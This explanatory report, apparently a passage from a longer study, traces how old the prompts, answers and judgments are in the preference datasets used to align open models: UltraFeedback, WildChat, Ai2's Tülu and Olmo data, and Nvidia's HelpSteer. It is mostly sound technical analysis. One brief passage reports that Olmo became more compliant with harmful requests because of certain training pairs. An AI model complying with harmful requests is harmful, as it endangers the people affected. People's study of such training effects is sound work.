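For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues offered the public free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to record the conversations. The dataset contains users' prompts and the models' replies, but no comparisons between replies. LMSYS-Chat-1M is a similar collection of a million conversations with 25 models. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) traces it to a public demo of the Vicuna model and to Chatbot Arena, so "Arena data" can mean either votes or just conversations.

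A developer can make preference pairs from WildChat by having current models answer the users' prompts and a judge pick the better answers, which combines prompts from 2023 or 2024 with new judgments. If the developer uses the recorded replies instead, the pairs also reflect what OpenAI's models would and wouldn't say at the time, and this changed during collection. In April and May 2023, Zhao and colleagues' filters flagged a larger share of the chatbot's turns as toxic than of the users' turns. The chatbot's share then dropped sharply, which they attribute mainly to a model update that OpenAI released on 27 June. Replies recorded a few months apart can therefore reflect different safety training.

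WildChat has grown since. *Adopt ≠ Adapt (2026)*, a study of how people's use of chatbots develops, uses a version that runs to 31 July 2025 and has about 2.5 million conversations after cleaning. But the researchers found huge spikes of activity late in the period and restricted their analysis to conversations before September 2024. The collection now includes more recent prompts, but these may be a poor sample of what people really ask.

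### How UltraFeedback turns ratings into pairs

UltraFeedback is the work of a group at Tsinghua University and several partners. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, built it in five steps:

1. **Prompts.** They took 63,967 prompts from six public collections. About 20,000 came from ShareGPT, where people post their ChatGPT conversations, and 10,000 each from UltraChat and Evol-Instruct, whose prompts are largely machine-written. The remainder came from FLAN, a collection of academic language tasks, and from TruthfulQA and FalseQA, which test whether a model repeats or accepts falsehoods.
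2. **Answers.** For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17. The pool ranged from GPT-4 and Google's Bard to small open models such as Alpaca 7B. An added instruction, for instance to be especially truthful, made the answers more varied.
3. **Ratings.** GPT-4 read the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. For every aspect it received a written description of what each score meant, and it had to give reasons.
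4. **Averages.** The mean of the four aspect scores became the answer's overall score.
5. **Pairs.** Of any two answers to a prompt, the one with the higher mean became the chosen answer.

Suppose GPT-4 scores one answer 5, 4, 4 and 5, for a mean of 4.5, and the other three answers average 4.25, 3.75 and 2.5. The four answers form six pairs, and the best answer is chosen in three of them. The second-best answer is chosen in two pairs and rejected in one, so "rejected" means only that GPT-4 scored the other answer higher. Six pairs for each of the 63,967 prompts would make 383,802. Cui and colleagues count 340,025, about 11 percent fewer, presumably because many answers tied.

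Averaging gives each aspect the same weight, so an answer that scores 5 for helpfulness and 3 for truthfulness ties with one that scores 3 and 5, if their other scores match. Cui and colleagues chose the equal weights in 2023, and that choice carries over to every model trained on the averaged scores.

GPT-4 probably did most or all of the rating between July 2023, when Meta released Llama 2, and October 2023, when the paper appeared, which makes the ratings 38 to 41 months old in December 2026. The answering models include the chat versions of Llama 2, and GPT-4 rated the four answers to each prompt together. The prompts are older. TruthfulQA dates from 2022 at the latest, and FLAN repackages tasks that academics had devised for earlier language models.

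Cui and colleagues tested how well GPT-4's ratings matched human preferences by training a reward model only on UltraFeedback. The model picked the answer that people had preferred in 66.7 percent of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and 68.4 percent of the Reddit comparisons. These figures rose to 71.0 and 73.7 percent when older human datasets were added to the training data. This is a respectable result for a machine judge, given that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own crowdworkers about 63 percent of the time. But the human choices in the test were also from 2023 or earlier, so the test supports using UltraFeedback as a stand-in only for the opinions of those years.

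### Why one dataset became the default

DPO had been public since May 2023, but for months nobody used it to train a model that attracted much notice. This changed in the fall, according to Lambert's *Tülu 3 (2024)*, a post launching an open post-training recipe of that name. Hugging Face released Zephyr-Beta and the Allen Institute for AI released Tülu 2, both trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. Lambert attributes the breakthrough to a lower learning rate, which makes each training step change the model less. Some of the dataset's reputation may therefore come from the discovery of a better setting. Other developers now knew that this combination of method, settings and data worked, and copying it was easier than testing another dataset.

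Cost also favored reusing public datasets. Lambert writes that open groups could not afford to spend $100,000 to $1 million on human preference data. UltraFeedback was free, and Cui and colleagues describe it as at least twice as large as any other public preference dataset they compared. They had replaced human judgment, the most expensive part of the work, with calls to a commercial model. In the same year, Nvidia's 200 contractors produced 37,120 usable ratings, about a seventh as many as UltraFeedback had.

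Licensing counted against UltraFeedback, whose ratings came from GPT-4. OpenAssistant's dataset carries the Apache 2.0 licence and HelpSteer carries CC BY 4.0, both of which allow commercial use. Wang and colleagues argued that the right to use GPT-4-rated data commercially was uncertain, because OpenAI's terms prohibited using its output to develop competing models. They called training on such output "potentially litigious" and doubted that GPT-4's ratings were reliable enough without human checks. Lambert likewise names OpenAI's terms as a reason commercial labs rely on answers from their own models. Later events suggest that the legal risk mattered less to academics and hobbyists.

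In November 2024, Lambert complained in *Tülu 3* that the open community had for too long been "relying mostly on one dataset", UltraFeedback, with only about 60,000 samples for DPO. That is roughly one pair per prompt, a fraction of the 340,025 pairs that the ratings allow. A year after Zephyr and Tülu 2, he still considered it arguably the best preference data available for open recipes. Many open models from 2024 therefore had newer base models but were trained on GPT-4 ratings from the same few months. If GPT-4 had an odd preference in the summer of 2023, comparing these models with one another would not have revealed it, because they would all have learned it.

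### A comparison two years later

In November 2025, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, published what they call the first systematic comparison of open DPO datasets. They chose five that often appear in papers and on lists of recommended data:

- UltraFeedback
- TuluDPO, the preference mixture behind Tülu 3, with 272,898 pairs
- ORPO, a mixture of 44,218 pairs from several public sources
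- HelpSteer2, the successor to Nvidia's first dataset
- Code-Preference-Pairs, more than 55,000 pairs of correct and deliberately broken programs

They trained the same two models, one from Meta's Llama family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family, on each dataset with identical settings, then tested them on fourteen benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming and instruction following. UltraFeedback raised the Llama model's average score from 50.1 to 51.4, while TuluDPO raised it to 54.0. The Qwen model's average rose from 56.6 to 58.4 with UltraFeedback and to 59.6 with TuluDPO. UltraFeedback was therefore still useful in 2025 but no longer the best choice. TuluDPO has more than four times as many pairs, so its larger gains do not show that its individual pairs are better.

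Djuhera and colleagues also checked individual pairs. An AI judge rated more than three quarters of UltraFeedback's prompts good or excellent. A separate reward model scored both answers in every pair. In UltraFeedback, TuluDPO, ORPO and HelpSteer2, it scored the rejected answer higher in 20 to 30 percent of pairs. Some UltraFeedback pairs had equal GPT-4 scores for both answers, so the choice between them was arbitrary.

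Competent judges often disagree about close pairs, as Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers did, so the evidence doesn't establish that a quarter of the labels are wrong. The reward model is also less independent than Djuhera and colleagues suggest. They report that its training data included HH-RLHF, Stanford Human Preferences and UltraFeedback itself, so its scores partly reflect preference data from 2022 and 2023.

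The researchers then built a new mixture, UltraMix, from all five datasets, keeping only pairs whose chosen answer the reward model also preferred. They removed duplicates too, because TuluDPO contains a substantial part of UltraFeedback. UltraMix has about 190,000 pairs, 30 percent fewer than TuluDPO. Training on it raised the Llama model's benchmark average to 56.0 and the Qwen model's to 62.1. Although UltraMix dates from 2025, it contains judgments from 2023, and the reward model used to filter it was trained partly on judgments from 2022. None of the 14 benchmarks measures whether the resulting answers suit what people want now.

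The overlap also makes it hard to count how many sources a model has learned from. A developer who combines UltraFeedback with TuluDPO gets many of the same prompts and ratings twice. Unless the developer removes the duplicates, GPT-4's ratings from 2023 get more weight and the average label age rises, even though TuluDPO is the newer dataset.

### Signs of use in 2026

Download counts give a rough idea of continuing interest. A copy of a Hugging Face page from 2 June 2026 lists HH-RLHF with three unlabelled figures, 169k, 39.1k and 1.75k, which in the site's usual order are rows, downloads and likes. About 39,100 downloads is a lot for a dataset more than four years old, but they may include students' exercises, automated tests and repeated downloads by the same program. They do not show that any company used the data in a product. A company could also be training on a copy it saved in 2022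 without adding to the count.

The same listing gives 26 May 2023 as the date Anthropic's dataset was last updated, 13 months after the paper. Treating this as the date of the judgments would understate their age by at least a year.

Individual projects show more about how people use the data. By July 2026, the Hugging Face user xiaoqingsun004 had used DPO to train a version of Olmo 3, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on HH-RLHF. The project, *Olmo HH Helpful*, used the "helpful-base" part of the dataset, Anthropic's earliest tranche of helpfulness comparisons. A model from a late-2025 family was therefore trained on judgments that were at least 51 months old. This is one person's experiment, not a product with known users.

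Researchers also reuse these datasets without using the judgments in them. *ORBIT (2026)*, a paper on adjusting a model's behavior without retraining it, uses only the questions from the first HelpSteer, not the contractors' ratings. MAT-Steer, one of the methods it is compared with, learns from answers that the contractors rated high or low, 500 of each per attribute. A count of papers that cite HelpSteer would not distinguish between these uses, although only MAT-Steer passes on the contractors' judgments from 2023.

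## 2023 to 2026: what Tülu and OLMo replaced and what they kept

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute, publishes its preference pairs along with its models, so outsiders can check what changed from one model to the next. It has two lines of chat models. Tülu is a post-training recipe that Ai2 has applied mainly to Meta's Llama models, while OLMo (spelled Olmo since version 3) is a family that Ai2 trains from scratch. The two lines share much of their preference data. Over three years, Ai2 replaced the answers and the judge more thoroughly than the prompts:

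| Model | Released | Prompts | Answers | What decides which answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 | Fall 2023 | UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback's 17 models | GPT-4's ratings from 2023 |
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | UltraFeedback and many others | 22 outside models and Tülu itself | GPT-4o's ratings from 2024 |
| OLMo 2 | 2024 | UltraFeedback and others | A varied pool of models | GPT-4o's ratings |
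| Olmo 3 Instruct | November 2025 | Many of the same, plus new ones | Mostly models from 2024 and 2025 | GPT-4.1's ratings, or the size of the model that wrote the answer |
| Olmo Hybrid | March 2026 | As for Olmo 3 | As for Olmo 3 | As for Olmo 3 |

### Tülu 3: an existing method with newer models

For Tülu 3, Ai2 repeated UltraFeedback's procedure with more prompts and newer models. The technical report *Tülu 3* lists 271,409 pairs for the model with 8 billion parameters (8B) and 334,302 for the 70B model. The 8B mixture breaks down as follows:

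| Source of the prompts | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that Tülu had already seen in SFT | 116,355 | 43% |
| Instructions from Tülu 2's SFT data with an added constraint | 65,530 | 24% |
| UltraFeedback | 41,635 | 15% |
| WildChat | 27,999 | 10% |
| New machine-written instructions | 19,890 | 7% |

A program can check the added constraints, such as a fixed number of paragraphs. The instructions they were added to come from a 2023 dataset. With the UltraFeedback prompts included, at least 39 percent of the pairs have a prompt that dates wholly or partly from 2023 or earlier.

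Ai2 dropped some older prompts for reasons other than their age. It removed the part of UltraFeedback that came from ShareGPT, since the people who posted those conversations had not agreed to their use in training. It did not use Nvidia's HelpSteer2 because that dataset also contains ShareGPT prompts. It also removed the TruthfulQA questions because it uses TruthfulQA to evaluate its models.

For most prompts, the four answers came from a pool of 22 models. For some prompts, one answer came from Tülu itself after SFT. GPT-4o (the 6 August 2024 version) replaced GPT-4 as the judge. The answer with the highest average rating was labeled chosen, and a randomly picked answer with a lower average was labeled rejected.

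Ai2 replaced the answers and the judgments but largely kept UltraFeedback's criteria and their equal weights. If two answers differed in warmth, or in how readily they gave medical advice, GPT-4o had to score that difference under criteria that researchers at Tsinghua had chosen more than a year earlier.

The 22 models in the pool also varied in age. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 are from 2024, but at least six others are from 2023, including Falcon 7B, two MPT models and Ai2's own Tülu 2.

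The 19,890 pairs with new machine-written instructions needed no judge. GPT-4o rewrote each instruction to relax one of its constraints, and a model then answered the rewritten version. Because this answer breaks a constraint in the original instruction, it could serve as the rejected answer.

Ai2's ratings are unusually easy to date because it names the exact version of GPT-4o it used as a judge. That version cannot have produced them before 6 August 2024, and Ai2 released Tülu 3 that November, so in December 2026 the ratings are between 25 and 28 months old. The procedure also suggests that the overlap Djuhera and colleagues found between UltraFeedback and Tülu 3's data consists mainly of prompts. If so, a developer who combines the two datasets includes the shared 2023 prompts twice but GPT-4's 2023 ratings only once.

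### What newer answers and judges added

Ai2 tested several of these choices separately. To see whether on-policy data helps, it made three sets of preference pairs from the same prompts. In the first, both answers came from other models. In the second, each pair had one answer from Tülu's SFT version and one from another model. The third mixed both kinds of pair. Training on data that included Tülu's own answers gave a better benchmark average than training on other models' answers alone, which agrees with the working assumption Lambert describes. Ai2 still relied mostly on outside models. Among the pairs with prompts from SFT, 19,444 are labelled on-policy and 96,911 are not.

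The choice of judge made less difference. Ai2 had five models rate the same answers to 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then trained a chat model on each set of ratings. The benchmark averages were:

- GPT-4o: 57.3
- Llama 3.1 405B: 57.2
- GPT-4 Turbo: 57.0
- GPT-4o mini: 56.9
- Llama 3.1 70B: 56.6

Ai2 picked GPT-4o largely because it was easy to use, cheap per request and fast in bulk. The small spread in average scores is good news for anyone who cannot afford the best judge, but it is weak evidence that the judges share the same norms. The average combines tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming, instruction following, chat and safety, so two judges could disagree about how blunt or cautious an answer should be without changing the average much. All five judges date from the spring and summer of 2024, so the test could not show what happens when a judge is several years old.

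In another experiment, Ai2 did compare older judgments with newer ones. It took the prompts from UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and another public preference dataset, MultiPref, and used its own procedure to generate new answers and judgments. Models trained on the regenerated pairs scored higher than models trained on the originals. The original HelpSteer2 ratings came from people, so in that case newer machine judgments of newer answers led to higher scores than older human judgments of older answers. Since Ai2 changed the answers and the judgments together, the gain could have come from either.

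The complete Tülu 3 mixture also did better than the original UltraFeedback, by 1.8 points for the 8B model and 3.3 points for the 70B model. Ai2's researchers suspect the larger model gained more because most of UltraFeedback's answers came from models less capable than the 70B model.

When Ai2 compared 100,000 prompts it had already used in SFT with new prompts from the same public datasets, the new ones gave slightly better results. Making more pairs from the same prompts did not help. A version of UltraFeedback with 383,000 pairs did about as well as one with 64,000, because both covered the same 64,000 prompts. These results give developers some reason to look for new prompts when they refresh a dataset, but no strong reason to discard the old ones.

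### How old the prompts in Olmo 3 are

OLMo 2 used the same kind of procedure as Tülu 3, with GPT-4o as judge and a varied pool of models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). For Olmo 3, released on 20 November 2025 (Ai2, *Olmo 3*, announcement), Ai2 built a new set of post-training data called Dolci. Of the family's two main versions, Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, while Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly, so it is closer to an ordinary chatbot.

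The preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct consists of 259,922 pairs. Ettinger and colleagues list the source of every prompt, so it is possible to calculate how many come from older collections:

| Source | Prompts | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 22,303 | 8.6% |
| FLAN | 16,120 | 6.2% |
| Evol CodeAlpaca (programming tasks) | 12,953 | 5.0% |
| OpenAssistant | 493 | 0.2% |
| **Sources first published by 2023** | **51,869** | **20.0%** |
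| WildChat | 30,248 | 11.6% |
| **With WildChat** | **82,117** | **31.6%** |

TableGPT, a collection of tasks about tables, also dates from 2023 and would add 1,218 prompts, or half a percentage point. The WildChat prompts were probably at least 18 months old when Olmo 3 came out, because Ettinger and colleagues cite as their source the paper on the original WildChat conversations, which date from April 2023 to May 2024. If Ai2 also drew on the enlarged collection, some of the prompts are newer.

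Because the calculation uses publication dates, some of the prompts are older than it suggests, especially the academic tasks in FLAN.

About 31 percent of the prompts come from other 2024 sources. Many of these are mathematics and programming problems that GPT-4o wrote for Tülu 3. They also include 26,671 safety prompts, a tenth of all the prompts, from datasets that Ai2 had already used for Tülu 3. The remaining 37 percent come from 2025 sources, but not all of these are entirely new. Some add new constraints to requests from the Tülu 3 data, and 10,000 are longer conversations that models generated from Tülu 3 prompts.

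Olmo 3 Think uses an older set of prompts. UltraFeedback, FLAN, Evol CodeAlpaca and OpenAssistant supply the prompts for 61,834 of its 200,000 preference pairs, or 31 percent. Including WildChat raises the share to 51 percent.

The age of a prompt matters more for some subjects than for others. An algebra problem from 2023 is as useful as a new one, but requests from 2023 and early 2024 are less representative of what people ask a chatbot in 2026, especially about subjects that barely existed then, such as AI agents with access to a user's email. A new judge can't fill this gap, because it rates only answers to prompts in the dataset.

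Early on, Ai2 capped WildChat prompts at 35 percent of the mixture, partly for practical reasons, and remarked that anyone who read them for a month would do the same. It also removed or reduced some kinds of request, such as simple greetings and requests for images, which Olmo cannot generate.

The answers are much newer than the prompts. For SFT, Ettinger and colleagues replaced example answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers by GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Many answers in the preference pairs come from Qwen 3, which Alibaba released in the same month. But in some of the longer conversations, the final pair compares an answer by GPT-4o with one by GPT-3.5, a model from the first generation of ChatGPT models.

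### Delta learning

Ai2 used two methods to choose the preferred answers for Olmo 3. In the first, an updated version of the procedure from Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, GPT-4.1 rated several answers. The second, delta learning, uses no judge. A large model and a small model answer the same prompt, and the large model's answer is automatically preferred. Ai2 used the 32B version of Qwen 3 as the large model and the 0.6B version as the small one.

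The idea comes from work on old preference data. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better. They used the rest to train Llama models from 2024, which could already write better answers than those in the data. SFT on the chosen answers lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average score over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same answers, paired with rejected ones, raised it slightly, to 64.5.

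In the paper's notation, μ(x, y) is the usefulness of answer y to prompt x. The hypothesis concerns pairs in which the chosen answer y_c is better than the rejected answer y_r,

μ(x, y_c) > μ(x, y_r),

but no better than what the model in training can already write. Imitating y_c would then hurt the model, or at best not help. Training it to prefer y_c over y_r can still improve it, because the difference between the answers (the "delta") shows which direction is better.

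In an experiment by Geng and colleagues, DPO taught Llama 3.2 3B to write far more bold headings than any of its training examples contained. The model initially averaged 5.9 headings per answer. After training on pairs in which an answer with three headings beat an answer with two, it averaged 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. When the answer with two headings won instead, the average fell to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings changed almost nothing. SFT on the answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4.

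Geng and colleagues then applied the method to Tülu 3. They kept its prompts and its SFT version but replaced the 22 models and GPT-4o with two small versions of Qwen 2.5. The 3B version wrote all the chosen answers and the 1.5B version all the rejected ones. The resulting model matched Tülu 3 on an average of 11 benchmarks, although the 3B version was no better than the model it was helping to train. Generating the answers took about 6 percent of the original computation, and Ai2 no longer needed GPT-4o's ratings, which had cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that some labels are wrong because the smaller model sometimes writes the better answer, but in their experiments the correct labels outweighed the wrong ones.

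The paper also proves a version of the result for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. With high probability, a student can improve by learning from the difference between a better and a worse teacher, even if either teacher alone would mislead it.

In *StalePO*, Dhaipule and colleagues found that ordinary DPO gained almost nothing from human corrections that a newer translation model had surpassed. Geng and colleagues did get a gain from answers that the model being trained had surpassed, but for UltraFeedback it was only 0.6 points. Both results suggest that old pairs lose much of their value as models improve, but don't become harmful as old example answers do. Developers can therefore keep using old pairs in DPO for longer than in SFT.

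Ai2 saw the same pattern in Olmo 3 Think. An early 7B version averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks after SFT. Further SFT on answers from the large Qwen 3 model reduced the average to 64.5, whereas DPO on pairs of answers from the large model and a small one raised it to 72.9.

### Dating a pair that nobody judged

A label's age is the time since the judgment behind it was made, but in delta learning no person or machine judges the individual pair. The closest equivalent is Ai2's decision in 2025 that Qwen 3 32B generally writes better answers than Qwen 3 0.6B. Ai2 made that decision once and applied it to every prompt, whatever the subject.

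For the Python function, preferring the larger model's answer is a good substitute for judgment, because its code is much more likely to run. For the advice, a model's size is only loosely related to what people would prefer. If the larger model is franker than the smaller one or adds more warnings, Olmo learns to do the same, without anyone at Ai2 having to decide whether that is better.

Any norms in that difference would come from Alibaba's training of Qwen 3, which ended by April 2025, though any human judgments behind Qwen 3 could be much older. Ai2 knew that answers can bring norms with them. It filtered reasoning that reflected Chinese political values out of the example answers for Olmo 3 Think, some of which came from Chinese models.

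Delta learning may still pass on fewer norms than an AI judge does. The two Qwen models come from the same family and probably learned similar manners, and DPO learns only from the differences between two answers. If both models decline a request in the same polite way, Olmo learns very little about declining from the pair. In that case, more of Olmo's norms would come from SFT. But the experiment with bold headings shows that DPO can greatly exaggerate a small, consistent difference, so even a slight difference in caution between the Qwen models could affect Olmo's norms.

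Ai2's pairs have had such side effects. Ai2 (2026) reports that Olmo became more compliant with harmful requests, and that the interpretability company Goodfire traced part of the increase to individual Dolci pairs. In these pairs, the chosen answer encouraged compliance and the rejected one discouraged it. Either of Ai2's methods could produce such a pair, because GPT-4.1 might rate a detailed answer above a refusal, and a large model might answer a request that a small one refuses.

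A delta-learning pair is probably best dated by when its answers were generated, with the release date of the two models listed as well. Ai2 must have generated the Qwen 3 answers and collected GPT-4.1's ratings between April and November 2025, which makes both 13 to 20 months old in December 2026. For the pairs that GPT-4.1 rated, this is the age of the label in the usual sense. For the others, it is the age of the text, and the age of the preferences remains an open question.

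### An update that did not raise the average

Ai2 did not plan from the start to combine these methods. It first tried to modernize the procedure behind OLMo 2's data in the obvious way, by replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as judge and using better models to write the answers. Ettinger and colleagues compared the result with OLMo 2's existing pairs and with several later attempts. Each time, they started from an early 7B version of Olmo 3 that had been through SFT. The average covers nine benchmarks, four of which appear in the table:

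| Preference data | Average | BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | MATH (mathematics) | IFEval (precise instructions) | AlpacaEval (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, SFT only | 51.9 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 83.2 | 23.8 |
| OLMo 2's pairs | 55.5 | 55.6 | 71.3 | 84.5 | 35.2 |
| Updated judge and models | 55.4 | 51.2 | 72.2 | 80.8 | 47.5 |
| The update, plus weak models in every comparison | 56.3 | 50.4 | 71.6 | 81.9 | 44.4 |
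| The same, with the worst answer as the rejected one | 57.4 | 53.6 | 72.6 | 82.3 | 47.0 |
| Delta learning only | 57.6 | 49.5 | 79.1 | 78.6 | 46.1 |
| Delta learning and GPT-4.1's ratings | 60.4 | 66.9 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 49.8 |

The update barely changed the average, which was 55.4 with the new pairs and 55.5 with the older ones. Ettinger and colleagues think this happened because the new models were too good. When all the answers to a prompt come from very capable models, the best and the next best hardly differ, and DPO learns little from the pair. They tested this explanation by making the rejected answers worse. Including weak models in every comparison raised the average by 0.9 points, and always rejecting the lowest-rated answer added another 1.1. These gains support the explanation, since the judge stayed the same and only the contrast grew, but they are modest, and no one tested whether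 the older pairs had more contrast.

If the explanation is right, the Falcon and MPT models from 2023 may have been more useful to Tülu 3 than their age suggests, because their weak answers would have given GPT-4o something to reject. A developer who replaces every model in the pool loses the contrast between weak and strong answers and has to restore it deliberately, as Ai2 did.

The average also hides opposite changes on different benchmarks, so whether the update failed depends on what the model is for. Replacing the older pairs with the updated data raised the score on AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge compares the model's answers with those of a reference model, from 35.2 to 47.5. Scores fell on most of the other eight benchmarks, by about 1.7 points on average across all eight, with the largest losses in reasoning and precise instruction-following.

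Combining delta learning with GPT-4.1's ratings gave the best result, 60.4. More than two thirds of its lead over delta learning alone comes from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, where the combination scored 66.9 and delta learning alone scored 49.5. Ettinger and colleagues conclude that a model learns different things from the two kinds of pairs.

None of the nine benchmarks measures whether a model's norms are current. Eight test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming or adherence to precise instructions. AlpacaEval comes closest, but it records an AI judge's preferences, and a judge with outdated preferences would reward outdated answers. Suppose that OLMo 2's pairs had taught a model to attach a warning to every medical answer, and that users no longer wanted this. Ai2 could have fixed the problem by replacing the pairs and seen no improvement in these scores, in which case a team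 that decides by the average score would have kept the older data.

A larger dataset isn't always better, which gives developers a reason to choose between old and new pairs instead of keeping them all. When Ettinger and colleagues increased the number of delta-learning pairs, scores on AlpacaEval and on a test of logic puzzles improved until around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, then levelled off or fell. They therefore treated dataset size as a setting to tune.

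### A human preference applied through a filter

People at Ai2 did directly influence one aspect of Olmo 3's manner, the length of its answers. GPT-4.1 tended to favor longer answers, and large models write longer answers than small ones, so training on both kinds of pairs pushed Olmo toward wordiness. In a fifth of the pairs, the chosen answer was more than 500 tokens (pieces of words), or several paragraphs, longer than the other. Ettinger and colleagues therefore kept chat pairs and longer conversations only if the two answers differed in length by no more than 100 tokens.

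The filter lowered the model's scores on some benchmarks, especially in mathematics, where long answers help. In the team's informal "vibe tests", members almost uniformly preferred the more concise model, and they decided to put usability first. After reinforcement learning, the concise model also scored better on the benchmarks.

This human preference about answer length dates from 2025 and came from the developers, not from hired raters or users. Ai2 applied it by removing pairs, much as Meta had used rules to remove emojis and apologies in Llama 3. A count of new judgments would not include it, although users probably notice an answer's length sooner than most of its other features.

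### Releases since Olmo 3

On 12 December 2025, three weeks after Olmo 3, Ai2 released Olmo 3.1, which did not include a new preference dataset. According to VentureBeat, Ai2 made Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B by applying the 7B model's recipe to a larger model. For Olmo 3.1 Think, Ettinger and colleagues extended reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps. Part of the reward in this stage comes from an AI judge that scores the model's latest answers, so the extra steps did involve new machine judgments, but these did not produce preference pairs.

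Ai2 (2026) introduced Olmo Hybrid, a 7B model with a different internal design from Olmo 3, in its March newsletter. The model reaches Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after training on 49 percent fewer tokens. According to the technical paper, *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), the Instruct version uses exactly the same DPO preference data as Olmo 3. Keeping the data fixed makes sense in a project about model design because it makes any difference in results easier to attribute to the design.

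Ai2 began a week of four releases at the end of November 2026. None of the language models in those releases that it had described by 1 December was a general chat model. *Introducing Olmicro* presents five small base models without post-training, and *Introducing DR Tulu 2* presents a research agent trained entirely in simulated search environments. Tülu 3, released two years earlier, was still on the list of open models on Ai2's website that week.

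Ai2 released new preference data for its chat models about once a year from 2023 to 2025. As of early December 2026, no newer set for a general chat model was known. Olmo Hybrid was nine months old by then. The machine judgments in its preference data were 13 to 20 months old, and about a fifth of the pairs used prompts from collections at least three years old.

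## 2024 to 2026: other open models and open reward models

Ai2 left nearly all the judging to AI models, but Nvidia has kept paying people to judge new answers, though it also reuses prompts from 2023 and 2024. Skywork AI, a Chinese company, gathered tens of millions of existing preference pairs and had people and models check the preference labels.

### New human judgments: HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3

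In February and March 2024, four months after the paper on the first HelpSteer, Nvidia had people rate answers for a successor. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of 10,681 prompts with two answers each, rated by about 1,000 annotators in the United States whom Nvidia hired through Scale AI. At least three people rated each answer. Their agreement on helpfulness was poor at first, at 0.465 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). It rose to 0.706 after Nvidia clarified the instructions for unclear cases and Scale AI removed unreliable raters. The published dataset excludes about half of all the ratings.

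The same annotators also compared the two answers directly. Nvidia held these comparisons back until October 2024 because it lacked the resources to test whether they were useful. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) turned them into 7,118 pairs. As of December 2026, the judgments are 33 or 34 months old, but dating them by the paper would give 26 months.

Annotators marked the winner as slightly better, better or much better, which gives each pair a strength m of 1, 2 or 3. Of the three loss formulas that Wang and colleagues compared, the best multiplied the usual one by this number:

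−m log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

A "much better" pair therefore pulls on the reward model three times as hard as a "slightly better" pair with the same scores.

For HelpSteer3, Nvidia started collecting judgments in August 2024 and released the data in March 2025, so in December 2026 they are between 21 and 28 months old. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions:

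| Part | Comparisons | Source of the prompts | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | WildChat, up to April 2024 | Scale AI |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | WildChat, up to April 2024 | Scale AI, with a relevant degree |
| Programming | 8,857 | ShareGPT, up to April 2023 | Scale AI, with work experience in software |
| Other languages | 8,063 | ShareGPT, up to April 2023 | Translated, a language-services company |

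The answers came from 17 models that were popular when the work began. As at Ai2, the prompts are the oldest part of the data. About 42 percent of them come from ShareGPT, the collection Ai2 had dropped over concerns about consent. Those prompts are at least 44 months old in December 2026. The annotators worked in many countries, but 85 percent of those on the general part were in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada.

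### What the annotators had to skip

The instructions for HelpSteer3 told annotators to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, or for unsafe content, even when the purpose was harmless. The examples include a novelist asking what the hero would put in a makeshift bomb, and an imagined conversation between a psychologist and a patient who self-harms. Annotators could also tick a box for an "unwarranted refusal", which counted against an answer. A model trained on the dataset can therefore learn not to refuse ordinary requests, but it can learn almost nothing about when it should refuse.

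Another rule required annotators to mark an answer as outdated if it missed anything that had happened up to the end of July 2024, and to skip questions that required later knowledge. For instance, they had to mark down an answer that gave Spain three European football titles, because Spain had won a fourth that month. An annotator working the following winter still had to apply the July cutoff. The rule covered only facts, so annotators could apply newer opinions about tone or tact.

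Nvidia also removed much of the disagreement. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 to 3, and Nvidia kept the three judgments closest together. If those differed by more than two points, it dropped the pair, on the grounds that the task was too subjective or that someone had missed something important. This makes the data more consistent, which is sensible for a question about chemistry. But people tend to disagree about a norm when it is changing, so the filter is likely to remove some of the pairs that would show the change.

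### Whether newer judgments worked better

Nvidia's experiments offer some evidence on how much the age of human judgments matters. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues trained the same Llama 3 model on four human datasets and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. The model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8, compared with 79.1 for OpenAssistant, 73.9 for Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 66.1 for the first HelpSteer. The newest data gave the best score by a wide margin, but the first HelpSteer, from late 2023, gave a lower score than comparisons from 2022. Nvidia used one annotator per answer for the first HelpSteer and at least three for the second, and drew the first set of prompts entirely from business tasks. These differences probably mattered more than the few months between the two collections.

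A later experiment compared old and new judgments by their effect on a chat model. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B with three reward models and tested it on Arena Hard and WildBench, where AI judges grade answers to difficult requests:

| Reward model | Arena Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original Llama) | 62.4 | 52.5 |
| Older one, trained on HelpSteer2 | 80.7 | 58.9 |
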